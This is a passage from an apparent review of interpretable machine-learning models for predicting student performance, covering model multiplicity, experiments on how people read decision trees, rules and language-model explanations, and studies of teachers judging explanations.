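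Developers can test for this with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample from the records at random, so that some students appear more than once and others not at all, and train a new model on it. They repeat this many times and compare the models. Frohnapfel and colleagues used this method on several datasets, including OULAD, Portuguese school grades and the dropout data. In nearly all cases, they found more conflicting predictions by resampling than by changing only the settings of the learning algorithm.

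In an experiment by Frohnapfel and colleagues with artificial data, half of the cases were so mixed that no model could do better than guess. Decision trees trained on a single sample still tended to agree about these cases, which made the predictions look more reliable than they were. Just 200 trees trained on resampled data reflected the uncertainty much better. But the researchers compared only the trees' predictions, so their results do not show how often the rules themselves would change.

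Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, removed about 1% of the records from a dataset on consumers. Most of the good trees remained good, but the best one could change. This suggests that a small change in the data may have little effect on accuracy but still change the explanation teachers see, because a developer normally gives them only the best tree.

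The size of the dataset also matters. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, randomly split each of seven public datasets into training and test data 100 times. On OULAD and the dropout data, a simple linear model beat predicting the average by about the same amount each time. On a dataset of 145 students, the model did no better than predicting the average in 17 of the 100 splits.

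Ma and Zhang also tested models on groups that were not in the training data. In data on 649 pupils from two Portuguese schools, the linear model explained 24% of the variation in final grades when it was trained on pupils from both schools. When it was trained on one school and tested on the other, it did worse than guessing the average grade for every pupil. Teachers should therefore be especially cautious about rules derived from another school's data.

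Stable accuracy does not guarantee a stable explanation, though. OULAD and the dropout data passed all of Ma and Zhang's tests, but the other researchers found hundreds or millions of competing models in these same sources.

### Whether to show teachers more than one model

The rules of a white-box model describe exactly how that model makes predictions, but they are only one of several possible accounts of the students. Cohausz, in *When Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022), distinguishes between explaining a model's decision and using the model to understand the world. She proposes first assuming that features important to a successful model also matter in real life, then using social theory to examine their causes. The Rashomon effect makes that assumption doubtful, because another successful model may use different features.

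A teacher checking a prediction should therefore also consider information that the rules leave out. Suppose the tree that uses absences flags a student who has submitted all the homework. Of the four students in the records who had low marks and many absences but had submitted at least half of the homework, only two failed, and the tree that uses homework would have predicted a pass. The teacher has good reason to question this warning, but couldn't tell that from the rule alone.

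Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, see the number of good models as an advantage. Users can choose one that suits them without losing accuracy, so a school might pick a model that does not use gender. Researchers can also look for features that matter across the whole set of models, which is better evidence of a feature's importance than its place in a single tree. For example, *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes a fast way to find good trees and counts how many of them use each feature across ten resampled datasets.

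No teacher could read two million trees, so a school would have to show a few examples or a summary. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend giving the conflict ratio to organisations that use a system, so that someone can look more closely at cases where the models disagree. This would direct teachers to some doubtful predictions that a single rule set would not reveal. But a low conflict ratio does not mean that a prediction is right. All the models learn from the same records, so they could all be wrong about the student who was in hospital.

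The number of contested predictions may also be small. The two trees in the example disagree about only 4% of students, although equally accurate models could in theory disagree about many more. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied models that predict whether prisoners will reoffend and also found far more agreement than the theoretical minimum. They suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the good models predicts. A school might prefer to use the highest, since a warning is meant to bring a student help. If it flagged every student whom either tree flagged, it would find 32 of the 50 failing students instead of 30, with two more false alarms.

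Kuzilek and Cavuş, and also Frohnapfel and colleagues, have computed sets of good models from student records, but neither group showed them to teachers. So it is still unclear whether a teacher who saw two conflicting trees would examine the prediction more carefully or simply accept the tree that confirmed what they already thought.

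## Reading experiments: how well people follow rules and trees

Some of the experiments below tested whether people could follow a rule set, a tree or another explanation. Others only asked people how well they understood the explanation, and some did both. Nearly all the participants were university students or paid online volunteers, not teachers.

### Tables, trees and rules

In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, decision trees and rules, using models that assess applicants for credit. Participants had to work out a model's output and identify how features influenced it, according to *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues). *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants were more accurate with tables than with trees or rules, and preferred tables.

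A decision table has a row for each combination of conditions. For the invented course, it would look like this:

| Midterm mark | Absences | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 8 or more | Will fail |
| Below 50 | Fewer than 8 | Will pass |
| 50 or above | Any number | Will pass |

In the table, a teacher only has to find the student's row and read across. The table also gives a reason for each "will pass" prediction, whereas the rule set covers all of these students with an "else". But tables grow quickly as features are added, and ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. Some rows can usually be merged, but a large table may still lose its advantage.

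### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage and colleagues studied what makes a rule set slow or difficult to read. They wrote rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants answered three types of question, illustrated here with the invented course. They predicted the output (what does the rule set predict for a student with a midterm mark of 45 and ten absences?), verified a given output (does "will pass" follow from the rules for this student?), and judged the effect of a change (would the prediction be different with three fewer absences?).

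The rule sets had two, five or ten lines. In other versions, Lage and colleagues changed the number of new concepts or how often the same condition appeared. The table gives the effect of each change on the time people took to reach a correct answer:

| Change to the rule set | Effect on time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second longer |
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds longer |
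| Defining concepts separately instead of spelling them out in the rules | 8 to 13 seconds longer |
| One more repetition of a condition | No clear effect |

New concepts had statistically significant effects in both settings, food and medicine, but extra lines had a significant effect in only one.

It may seem surprising that separate definitions slowed people down. Here is how the same rule might look with a definition and without one:

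```
With a definition:
   disengaged = fewer than 2 logins a week AND no forum posts
   IF midterm mark is below 50 AND disengaged THEN will fail

Spelled out:
   IF midterm mark is below 50 AND fewer than 2 logins a week
      AND no forum posts THEN will fail
```

Lage and colleagues expected the definition to help because it makes the rule shorter. They suggest the definition may have made the rule set harder to scan. A developer who combines several website counts into one "engagement" feature may cause the same problem, since the teacher has to look up what counts as engagement.

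None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer over the harder rule sets. A teacher might not take that extra time at the end of a working day. Still, ten extra seconds for each of 40 flagged students adds up to less than seven minutes, so reading time alone is not a strong objection to rule sets of this size.

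The type of question mattered more. People were less accurate when judging the effect of a change than when predicting the output, and they took 9 to 21 seconds longer. Teachers have to judge the effect of a change when a student asks what would have made a difference.

The results have two limits. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed the answers of only 367, because nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. Many of those who failed were probably rushing to get paid, but the results cover only people who had already shown they could read the rules, so we can't tell from them how many teachers could. The longest rule sets also had only ten lines, not counting definitions, while the C4.5 trees that Alsubhi and colleagues trained on student grades contained about 170 to 200 conditions. We can't assume that each extra line would still add only a second in a model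 of that size.

"Verifying" in this experiment also meant only checking whether a recommendation followed from the rules, not whether it was right for the alien. In a school, this would be like confirming that the rule flags a student with a mark of 45 and ten absences. A teacher could do this perfectly for all 40 flagged students in the invented course without noticing that ten of them would pass.

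### How people rate a tree against other explanations

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared a decision tree with six other kinds of explanation and with no explanation. Their 286 online participants read 14 short scenarios about imaginary people and answered a multiple-choice question about each, with suggestions from a virtual assistant. The tree was a flow chart with three true-or-false checks. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, so they were probably clearer than the output of real software.

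Afterwards, participants rated 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning", on a seven-point scale. The total could range from 30 to 210:

| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 |
| Similar earlier cases | 172 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 |
| Feature importance | 167 |
| Share of experts who chose each answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | 164 |
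| No explanation | 158 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 |

Only the counterfactual explanation led to significantly higher scores than no explanation. The tree led to higher scores than the list of probabilities. With only about 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between the other types.

The group that received no explanation averaged 158, well above the midpoint of 120, even though many of the statements were about "the explanations". This is a reason to doubt the questionnaire. These participants may have been rating how sensible the assistant's suggestions seemed. If so, the other groups may have done the same, and a high score would be poor evidence that anyone understood a tree.

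The questionnaire scores also correlated only weakly with how accurately people answered the questions, at 0.15, which means they accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Their correlation with trust was much higher, at 0.56. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the eight groups, and neither did the number of times people accepted the assistant's advice, which was wrong in five of the 14 scenarios.

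### A tree with two levels or five

In the largest of these experiments, Lünich and Keller (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, 2024) showed 1,047 students in Germany a decision tree that predicted whether a student would drop out. The participants came from an online panel and averaged 25 years old, and 37.5% studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

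Each participant saw one of four versions of a decision tree. The tree had either two levels of questions or up to five, and a note below it gave its accuracy as 65% or 95%. Lünich and Keller based the trees on a real system in development but left out features that might be discriminatory.

Participants then rated statements from 1 to 5. Three were about their own understanding, including "I am able to understand the explanations with my prior knowledge". Others measured informational fairness (whether the explanation seemed comprehensible and coherent) and distributive fairness (whether the system seemed to treat students as they deserved). The survey took about six minutes and didn't test whether participants could follow the tree.

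The table shows the effects as standardised coefficients, where 0 means no effect and values around 0.1 are small:

| Outcome | Effect of a simpler tree | Effect of higher stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Informational fairness | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Distributive fairness | 0.10 | −0.03 |

All three effects of simplicity were statistically significant, and none of the effects of accuracy were, but with so many participants even a very small effect can be significant. A coefficient of 0.08 means that if we picked one student at random from each group, the one with the simpler tree would report better understanding about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if simplicity made no difference. Lünich and Keller conclude that trees with two to five levels do not harm self-rated understanding or perceived fairness.

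Students noticed the accuracy figure. They agreed more that the tree was highly accurate when the note said 95% (about 3.3 on the five-point scale) than when it said 65% (about 2.8). But the figure did not affect their self-rated understanding or how fair they considered the system. The result for understanding makes sense, because an inaccurate tree can be as easy to read as an accurate one. The result for fairness is more worrying, because a tree that is 65% accurate is wrong about roughly one student in three, and in the invented course it would do worse than predicting a pass for everyone. Lünich and Keller suggest that students may not appreciate the risks of an inaccurate system, or may have paid little attention to accuracy because the errors had no consequences for them.

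Schools may therefore need more than a readable tree and an accuracy figure to make people sceptical of a poor model. The figure would probably be more useful with a comparison, such as the accuracy of predicting that everyone will pass, or with the number of false alarms. Lünich and Keller did not test either addition.

Students who felt they understood the tree also considered it fairer. The coefficient was 0.69 for informational fairness and 0.43 for distributive fairness, both much larger than any effect of the tree itself. Part of the link with informational fairness comes from the wording, because one of the statements used to measure it, "The reasons for the prediction are understandable", is nearly the same as saying that one understands the tree. There was some evidence that understanding mattered less for distributive fairness among students who trusted their university. They may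 accept a system because of who runs it, without looking closely at how it works.

The experiment gives little direct evidence about teachers. The participants judged a system that might one day make predictions about them, while a teacher would use it to make decisions about other people. They also saw only the tree and no student's record, so they had no prediction to check. The study also doesn't show how people react when a tree contains something implausible, such as high grades leading to a prediction of poor performance. Teachers would need to notice such problems to check a model.

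### Why deeper trees did better in Cardiff

An earlier experiment at Cardiff University seems to contradict Lünich and Keller. Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, asked 57 psychology students to predict which of two regions a wine came from, using seven measurements such as its alcohol content and colour intensity. They told the students that an AI could do this almost perfectly and asked them to try to match it. Some students were given no explanation, and the others were given a surrogate tree with one, two or three levels.

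Students classified 60 wines, learning after each one whether they were right, and then classified 60 more without feedback. Those with a tree did much better than those without one. The depth of the tree made little difference to their accuracy, but students with the three-level tree took roughly three times as long over each wine as those with the one-level tree.

Students with deeper trees rated their understanding of the AI and their trust in it higher, even though they were no better at the task. Accuracy was already high in all three groups with a tree, so a real difference in understanding might not have shown up. Still, the students' answers do not support the conclusion, based on the ratings alone, that the three-level tree was clearly more useful.

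Several differences between the experiments could explain why shallow trees did better in one and deep trees in the other:

| | Lünich and Keller | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,047 | 57 |
| Levels in the tree | 2, or up to 5 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Role of the tree | The predictor itself | A surrogate for an AI |
| Experience with the tree | Saw it once in a short survey | Used it to classify 120 wines |
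| Main ratings | Understanding and fairness | Understanding, trust, and how complete, detailed and accurate the explanation was |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the results. Zhang and colleagues combined seven ratings into their measure of understanding, including how complete and how detailed the tree's explanation was. A tree with three levels is more detailed than a tree with one, so it should score higher on those questions even if it is no easier to follow. Lünich and Keller's statements were about whether the student could understand the explanation, which favours a simple tree.

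Whether the tree approximates the AI or is the whole model also matters. A surrogate tree with a single question leaves out most of what a complex AI does, and the Cardiff students had reason to suspect this because they could see seven measurements on the screen but only one in the tree. Those shown one-level or two-level trees generally trusted the AI less than those shown no tree. In the German experiment the tree was the whole model, so even the two-level version fully described how the system made its predictions.

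Practice may have helped with the deeper trees too. Someone who has used a three-level tree for 120 wines has had time to learn it, unlike someone who sees a five-level tree once in a six-minute survey. Zhang and colleagues also mention that students who had worked hard with a deep tree may have rated it highly to justify the effort.

The two experiments' results may be compatible. If readers are most comfortable with two or three levels, ratings would rise from one level to three and fall from two to five. Zhang and colleagues expect readers to struggle eventually as trees grow, but their deepest tree was too small to test this. Neither experiment used anything close to the 362 leaves of the ordinary tree that Casalino and colleagues grew from OULAD.

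### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can understand everything in an explanation and still draw conclusions that it does not support. Xuan and colleagues tested this with 200 online participants in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The explanations were for a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from seven features, such as blood glucose and body mass index. The model was a decision tree that used only three of the features for about half of the participants, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, for the rest.

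Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, shown as a tree diagram or an equation; a bar chart of feature importance; a counterfactual; and a plot of how the prediction changed with two of the features. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement was about information in the explanation, and the other was about information it did not contain, so the correct answer to the second was always "cannot infer".

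| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Correct about what it did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of two features | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model itself | 50% | About 27% |

The approximate figures are calculations from the coefficients of Xuan and colleagues' statistical model. Guessing among three answers would give 33%.

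The plot and the bar chart were the easiest to understand, but they were also among the easiest to misread. For the invented course, absences might be at the top of a bar chart of feature importance. Many teachers would conclude that this student's absences had raised the predicted risk. But a global chart shows only how much the model relies on absences in general. The student may have had perfect attendance, which lowered the risk.

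Showing participants the model itself was not a safe alternative, because only half of their answers about what it showed were correct. They did about equally well with the tree and the equation, though most people would expect a small diagram to be easier. They were also somewhat more likely to over-interpret explanations of the tree than of the equation. Lünich and Keller, however, report that their participants generally felt they understood trees with up to five levels. The two studies used different participants and trees, and Xuan and colleagues asked only one question of each type about each explanation, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that people who feel they understand a tree actually do.

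Confidence was also a poor guide to mistakes. People who correctly judged statements about something in the explanation were more confident than those who got them wrong, but when a statement was about something missing from the explanation, the people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident. So a school could not find these misreadings by asking its teachers how sure they were. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits next to it and adding other explanations to fill the gaps. For example, a developer could write under the bar chart that it does not show whether a feature raised or lowered a particular student's risk.

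### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn charts and lists of numbers into sentences, which may help teachers who find feature-importance charts confusing. Silva and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that people will like such sentences. A sentence about how many experts had chosen each answer scored 166 for explainability, while a table of probabilities scored 145.

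*illuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on a neural network that used the first five weeks of activity to predict whether students would pass an online course. LIME or one of two counterfactual methods explained the predictions. A language model then selected the most relevant points and turned them into a short text with advice for the student. Its instructions came from theories of how people explain things to each other, such as the theory that a good explanation concentrates on unusual events that the listener can control.

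The researchers recruited 114 university students and asked them to imagine that the predictions were about their own courses. Students repeatedly chose their favourite from four explanations, three written by the language model and one standard. They chose one of the language model's explanations 89.5% of the time. Choosing at random would have produced 75%, so the preference is clear but weaker than the 89.5% suggests. Students also rated the new explanations higher. For example, one version averaged 4.18 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.59 for the standard explanations.

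None of this tested understanding. Swamy and colleagues did assess how understandable the texts were, but they used readability formulas and the judgements of GPT-4o, one of the three language models that had written the texts. They also report that the explanations could improve students' performance by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the explanation method. These gains were simulated, not measured in students' actual marks. Each student chose an action, such as attempting more problems, and the researchers increased the matching features in the data and ran a prediction model again. This assumes that changing a feature changes the result, which may be false for the same reasons that apply to rules.

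A language model can also add claims that are not in the original explanation. Swamy and colleagues checked for this, mostly by having GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about each text. With most sets of instructions, at least 92% of the texts relied only on the results of the explanation method. With a basic instruction to contrast what happened with what could have happened, between 45% and 65% did. A teacher who read only the text could not tell which statements the language model had added.

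Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, asked a similar question about a wider range of charts. Their 128 online participants saw each of seven explanations, including SHAP and LIME charts, twice, once without text and once with text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The examples covered topics such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards, but none involved students, rules or decision trees.

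After each example, participants rated their trust in the prediction and their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works". With the text, the average rating rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. Both ratings improved in all seven examples, and people with the least experience of such charts benefited most. This is encouraging for teachers, most of whom have probably never seen a SHAP chart. But these are again only ratings, and Xuan and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to assume that people who felt they understood the charts interpreted them correctly. In addition, only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the checks for attention and honesty, although Truss and colleagues repeated the analysis with those 75 and regard the results as conclusive.

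The texts did more than translate the charts, because the instructions also told the language model to present the explanation as a support for decisions and to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards, for example, noted that similar images had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. Participants may have trusted the predictions more partly because they had read good news about the system. They did not have to judge whether any predictions were right, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

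## Studies with teachers

Teachers know their subject and often know the student, so they may read an explanation differently from the students and online volunteers in the reading experiments. But most studies with teachers are small, and most collected teachers' opinions without testing what they could do with the explanation. Nearly all used explanations other than rules, usually charts of feature importance. None of the studies below used a decision tree.

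*Explainability in Predictive Learning Dashboards*, a 2026 review of 22 studies of dashboards for educators, found a gap between technical explainability and usefulness for teaching. A dashboard may correctly describe how a model works but give a teacher little help in planning a lesson. The review proposes judging dashboards on criteria beyond accuracy, especially clarity, user control and fit with teaching. These criteria are sensible, but a dashboard could meet them all and still leave teachers unable to spot a wrong prediction.

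### Experts' ratings of fuzzy rules

*Evolving fuzzy classification for human-centered explainable learning analytics in virtual environments* (Casalino, Castellano and Zaza, 2025) is the one study that used IF-THEN rules. Its algorithm groups students in OULAD by similar activity, even when only some students' results are available, and updates the groups as the course goes on. It then generates fuzzy rules, with conditions such as "low" or "high", based on a typical member of each group.

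Domain experts, who were not necessarily teachers, rated the rules for clarity, usefulness and accuracy, and generally found them informative and useful. The accuracy rating is the hardest to interpret, because experts can judge whether a rule is plausible but need students' results to tell whether it is accurate. Most experts would probably accept "IF activity is low THEN will fail" whatever its precision, since it agrees with common sense.

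Carvalho and colleagues' review found interviews in which instructors largely agreed with rules about computational thinking, but these interviews have the same weakness. To test whether experts can recognise a bad rule, researchers would have to include some rules they know are bad and count how many the experts reject.

### Explanations based on the subject or on the data

Several studies asked science teachers about programs that group students by what they seem to know, instead of predicting who will fail. Feldman-Maggor, Nazaretsky and Alexandron (2024), in *Explainable AI for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, interviewed twelve teachers about one such program, which had sorted high-school students into four groups by their right and wrong answers to 13 chemistry questions. To explain the groups, the researchers trained a random forest to reproduce them, which it did for about 92% of the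 students in the test data. They then used SHAP to find the questions that most influenced its classifications.

The teachers saw two mock-ups, one with the most important questions overall and one with the most important questions for each group:

| Teachers' opinion | Overall | For each group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the explanation and its display | 6 | 5 |
| Accepted the explanation but not its display | 2 | 3 |
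| Undecided | 3 | 0 |

Feldman-Maggor and colleagues point out that nobody was undecided about the explanations for each group, but those counts cover only eight of the twelve teachers, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. One of the undecided teachers said of the overall explanation, "I have to try it myself to trust it", which is reasonable because the explanation was part of a mock-up.

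The explanations also had a weakness that a teacher could easily miss. Questions 5, 6, 8 and 9 were the most important for two different groups, but most students in one group had answered them correctly, while most in the other had got three of the four wrong. A teacher who looked only at the importance of the questions might plan the same lesson for two groups with opposite needs. The dashboard also had a coloured table of each group's answers, which would prevent this mistake, but the interviews did not test whether teachers used the table and the importance of the questions together.

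In a larger study, *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance*, Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues (2025) asked 41 working chemistry teachers to judge several types of explanation for an AI system's recommendations. They measured how understandable the teachers found the explanations, how much they trusted the system and whether they accepted its recommendations. Because each teacher judged several types, differences between teachers can't account for the results.

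Teachers found domain-driven explanations easier to understand than data-driven ones. Broadly, a domain-driven explanation uses the concepts of the subject, while a data-driven one uses patterns an algorithm found in the records. For a group of chemistry students, a data-driven explanation might list the questions that best separate it from the other groups. A domain-driven one might be that these students can balance an equation but can't convert grams to moles.

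Most rules about student performance are data-driven in this sense, including the one about midterm marks and absences in the 200-student course. A teacher might learn more from a rule about students who missed the classes on fractions and then got the fractions questions wrong. But an algorithm can find such a rule only if the school records marks and attendance by topic, and few of the datasets in the data-mining studies were that detailed.

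If an expert writes a domain-driven explanation after looking at a group's answers, it is the expert's interpretation of what the algorithm did. It could be easy to understand, and even true of the students, without describing how the algorithm sorted them.

Understandability, trust and acceptance were positively correlated in the study. This fits the researchers' theory that understanding leads to trust and trust to acceptance, but correlations do not establish that order. For example, teachers may say they understand a system because they already trust it.

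Whether teachers would adopt such a system also depended on their views on teaching and on whether it would reduce their workload. A teacher might therefore reject a recommendation they understand because they would teach the topic differently, or accept a doubtful one because it saves planning time.

Some of the same researchers had earlier designed a training programme to increase teachers' trust. In *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology*, Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022) had science teachers try AI-Grader, a program that assesses students' answers. The researchers explained how the program makes decisions compared with human experts, and how it could complement teachers instead of replacing them. These explanations reduced the teachers' concerns and improved their trust. That is useful when teachers refuse to use a good program, but a general rise in trust could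 also make them less likely to question the program when it is wrong.

Experts' time is expensive, so researchers have also asked whether a language model could write the explanations. In *Human Experts Vs. LLMs*, 16 chemistry teachers compared ChatGPT's explanations of student groups with human experts' explanations, without knowing which were which. They generally preferred ChatGPT's for groups with simple patterns of answers and the experts' for groups with complex ones. Automatic explanations may therefore be weakest for the students teachers most need help understanding.

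Teachers' preferences are also a poor guide to their performance. Li, Shan, Raković and colleagues (2025) studied educators who graded work with AI assistance. According to *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators' grading and feedback practices*, a summary by the software company Claire Labs, the educators were much more satisfied with explanations in sentences than with highlighted words, but their grading did not become significantly more accurate.

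New studies may not close this gap. Klein and Röpke (2026), in *Toward the Alignment of Understandability, Reasoning, and Explainability in TEL*, argue that teachers may not understand a system even if it is technically transparent. They plan workshops where teachers and students help design explanations, but their planned survey would again ask teachers how well they think they understand.

### Professors who trusted a misleading explanation

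Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Explainers*, came closer to a test because they deliberately showed one wrong explanation. They interviewed 26 university educators and used the first five interviews to improve the procedure. The other 21 educators all taught technical subjects, and more than half had taught an online course, so they were probably better prepared than most teachers.

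Participants each considered two courses. The researchers told them a neural network could predict with high accuracy who would pass each course. Participants first chose the features they expected to indicate success or failure, such as the time a student spent on videos or the number of different quiz problems a student tried. They then saw three bar charts of feature importance for each course. One came from LIME and one from SHAP. For the third, the researchers took an explanation from a method related to counterfactuals and switched some features from signs of passing to signs of failing. The charts were not labeled with the methods' names, and their order changed between courses.

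Participants chose the chart they trusted most. The percentages in the study correspond to these numbers of people:

| Course | SHAP | LIME | Misleading chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, partly taught in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

As a group, these educators picked the misleading chart in 12 of their 42 choices (29%), barely less often than the about 33% expected by chance. They were much better at avoiding it for the first course than for the second and third.

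Only three of the 21 participants chose the same method for both courses, which Swamy and colleagues treat as a sign of inconsistency. This is weaker evidence, because participants did not know which method produced each chart, and a method may well give a better explanation for one course than for another.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the explanation that agreed with what they already believed. Their data only partly supports this, since the features participants picked beforehand matched the explanation they later trusted in only about a quarter of cases. But participants had little else to judge by, because they saw neither the neural network's workings nor any individual student's record. They could tell whether a chart was plausible, but not whether it was accurate. With a white-box model, they could have compared an explanation with the model itself.

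In the last part of the interview, the same educators saw the features whose importance differed most between the two courses, and 18 of the 21 suggested at least one improvement to the course, such as shorter videos or a more even spread of quiz problems. These suggestions may be excellent, but educators can get ideas just as easily from a misleading explanation, so the number of suggestions is not evidence that the explanations were right. Some participants found it hard to accept that an important feature was not necessarily a cause of success.

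### Features that teachers objected to

In some studies, educators objected to the model itself. Kwakye's doctoral thesis, *Towards Transparent and Interpretable Predictions of Student Performance Using Explainable AI* (2024), used data from one secondary school to train an ensemble of decision trees to predict grades in GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Nine teachers, five school leaders and 22 pupils then judged the explanations, which were mostly SHAP charts, either in a fixed report or on an interactive dashboard. The dashboard let them ask, for example, what would happen if a pupil's attendance improved by 10%.

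In the survey, 78% of participants agreed that the explanations were mostly understandable, and 64% trusted the model more after seeing them. Most found simple bar charts and summaries clearer than the interactive displays. One teacher liked the bar charts but found the graphs with "lines and colours going everywhere" too much.

The interviews are more informative than these ratings. The explanations showed that the model's inputs included whether a pupil spoke English as an additional language (EAL), had special educational needs or received free school meals. One teacher objected, "Just because a student is EAL doesn't mean they're going to do worse." A school leader worried about labelling children before the school had taught them properly, and a pupil thought it unfair to base a prediction on things they could not change.

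The explanation enabled these participants to check the model. The teacher's objection may mean that language background does not help to predict grades, which a developer could test by training the model without it and comparing the accuracy. It may instead mean that schools should not judge pupils by their background, which could be right even if the feature makes predictions more accurate. In that case, the developer's test would not satisfy the teacher.

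Kwakye suggests leaving sensitive features out of the explanations for pupils, or adding enough context to prevent misunderstandings. If they were left out, the model would still use those features and make the same prediction, but pupils would lose the information that led them to object.

The explanation method also affects what a teacher can object to. For one pupil's English prediction, SHAP ranked language background as the most important feature, while LIME gave every feature an importance of zero. A teacher who saw only the LIME result would have had no reason to question the use of language background.

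Kwakye also found a less obvious fault. The explanations sometimes listed a pupil's age or date of admission as important, but these features turned out to indicate which version of the exam the pupil had taken, since the GCSEs had changed over the years. The model would therefore be relying on something from which a school can learn little about its current pupils. A person can recognise this only if they see the feature in the explanation and also know the history of the exam.

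Other teachers used the explanations to confirm what they already thought. The model relied heavily on a test of verbal reasoning, and several teachers said they would now take that test more seriously as an early warning. Doing so may be sensible, but an equally accurate model might not rely on the test.

Teachers and school leaders consistently wanted the predictions to support their judgement without replacing it. Some feared that a good prediction would lead a school to overlook a pupil's behavioural or personal problems. Kwakye concludes that staff must be able to question and override the model.

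Letting teachers override predictions improves decisions only if they can tell which predictions are wrong. In the 200-student course, 30 of the 40 flagged students did fail, so a teacher who overrode warnings at random would be wrong three times out of four. The fear about good predictions matters here too, because 20 of the 50 failing students received no warning. To help them, a teacher would have to override a "will pass" prediction, and a student who hasn't been flagged is less likely to get a second look.

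### An instructor who had a feature replaced

In one case, an educator's objection led the developers to change the model. Duan, Bo and colleagues worked with the instructor of an introductory computing course at an American university for *Towards Transparent and Trustworthy Prediction of Student Learning Achievement*. They trained four models on records from 131 students to predict the final exam mark from two earlier exam marks, lab marks, attendance, and the score and time for nine exercise assignments.

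The instructor saw SHAP charts for each model as a whole and for two students. In three of the four models, a higher exercise score lowered the predicted exam mark. One student had the highest possible exercise score, which lowered those three models' predictions by 0.7 to 2.2 points. The other student had a lower exercise score, which raised the same models' predictions by 1.1 to 2.2 points. The instructor accepted that students who took longer over the exercises might do worse, but not that a better exercise score should lower anyone's predicted mark. He also worried about how receiving a lower prediction would affect hard-working students.

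His objection prompted the researchers to look at the data again. The last column of the table is a calculation from their averages:

| Final exam mark | Students | Average exercise score | Average minutes on exercises | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or below | 5 | 293 | 200 | 1.5 |
| 51–60 | 6 | 380 | 446 | 0.9 |
| 61–70 | 16 | 357 | 368 | 1.0 |
| 71–80 | 22 | 388 | 360 | 1.1 |
| 81–90 | 42 | 373 | 332 | 1.1 |
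| 91–100 | 40 | 382 | 295 | 1.3 |

Exercise scores hardly differed between the groups, except for those of the weakest five students. Students who got 51 to 60 on the exam had almost the same average as those who got more than 90. The relation in the models therefore came from the data. Among students with similar exam and lab marks, those with higher exercise scores may have done slightly worse, perhaps because they needed more practice. This would not mean that the exercises harmed them.

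Together with the instructor, the researchers replaced the exercise score and the exercise time with a single feature, the score per minute. A higher value now raised the predicted mark in all four models, and the instructor found this more intuitive and the predictions more trustworthy. The typical error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, also fell in three of the models:

| Model | Error before | Error after |
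|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 12.17 | 11.88 |
| Random forest | 12.51 | 11.79 |
| Linear regression trained in small steps | 12.58 | 12.43 |
| Support vector machine | 16.15 | 16.26 |

These differences are small and come from about 39 test students in a single random split, so another split might have given a different result. The researchers had also chosen the original features by how well they worked on the test students, so none of the errors is a reliable estimate of the error in a new course.

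The new feature, score per minute, could raise the predictions for the students who most needed help. The five students who did worst in the exam earned about 1.5 points a minute, more than any other group, probably because they gave up on the exercises early. That figure is only an average for five people, and their earlier exam marks would still lower their predictions. But the instructor's approval did not reveal the problem, because the idea that efficient students do well is plausible and true of most of the course.

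The support vector machine, the one model that had agreed with the instructor from the start, was also the least accurate of the four. An explanation that makes sense to an expert is therefore not enough reason to choose a model.

This is still the clearest case of a teacher using an explanation to check a model. He noticed a relation that made no sense to him, and the developers investigated it and changed the features. He might have raised the same objection to a set of rules if a rule for failing had contained a condition such as "exercise score above 380". However, an algorithm such as C4.5 might have left out such a weak relation, and then he would not have seen it.

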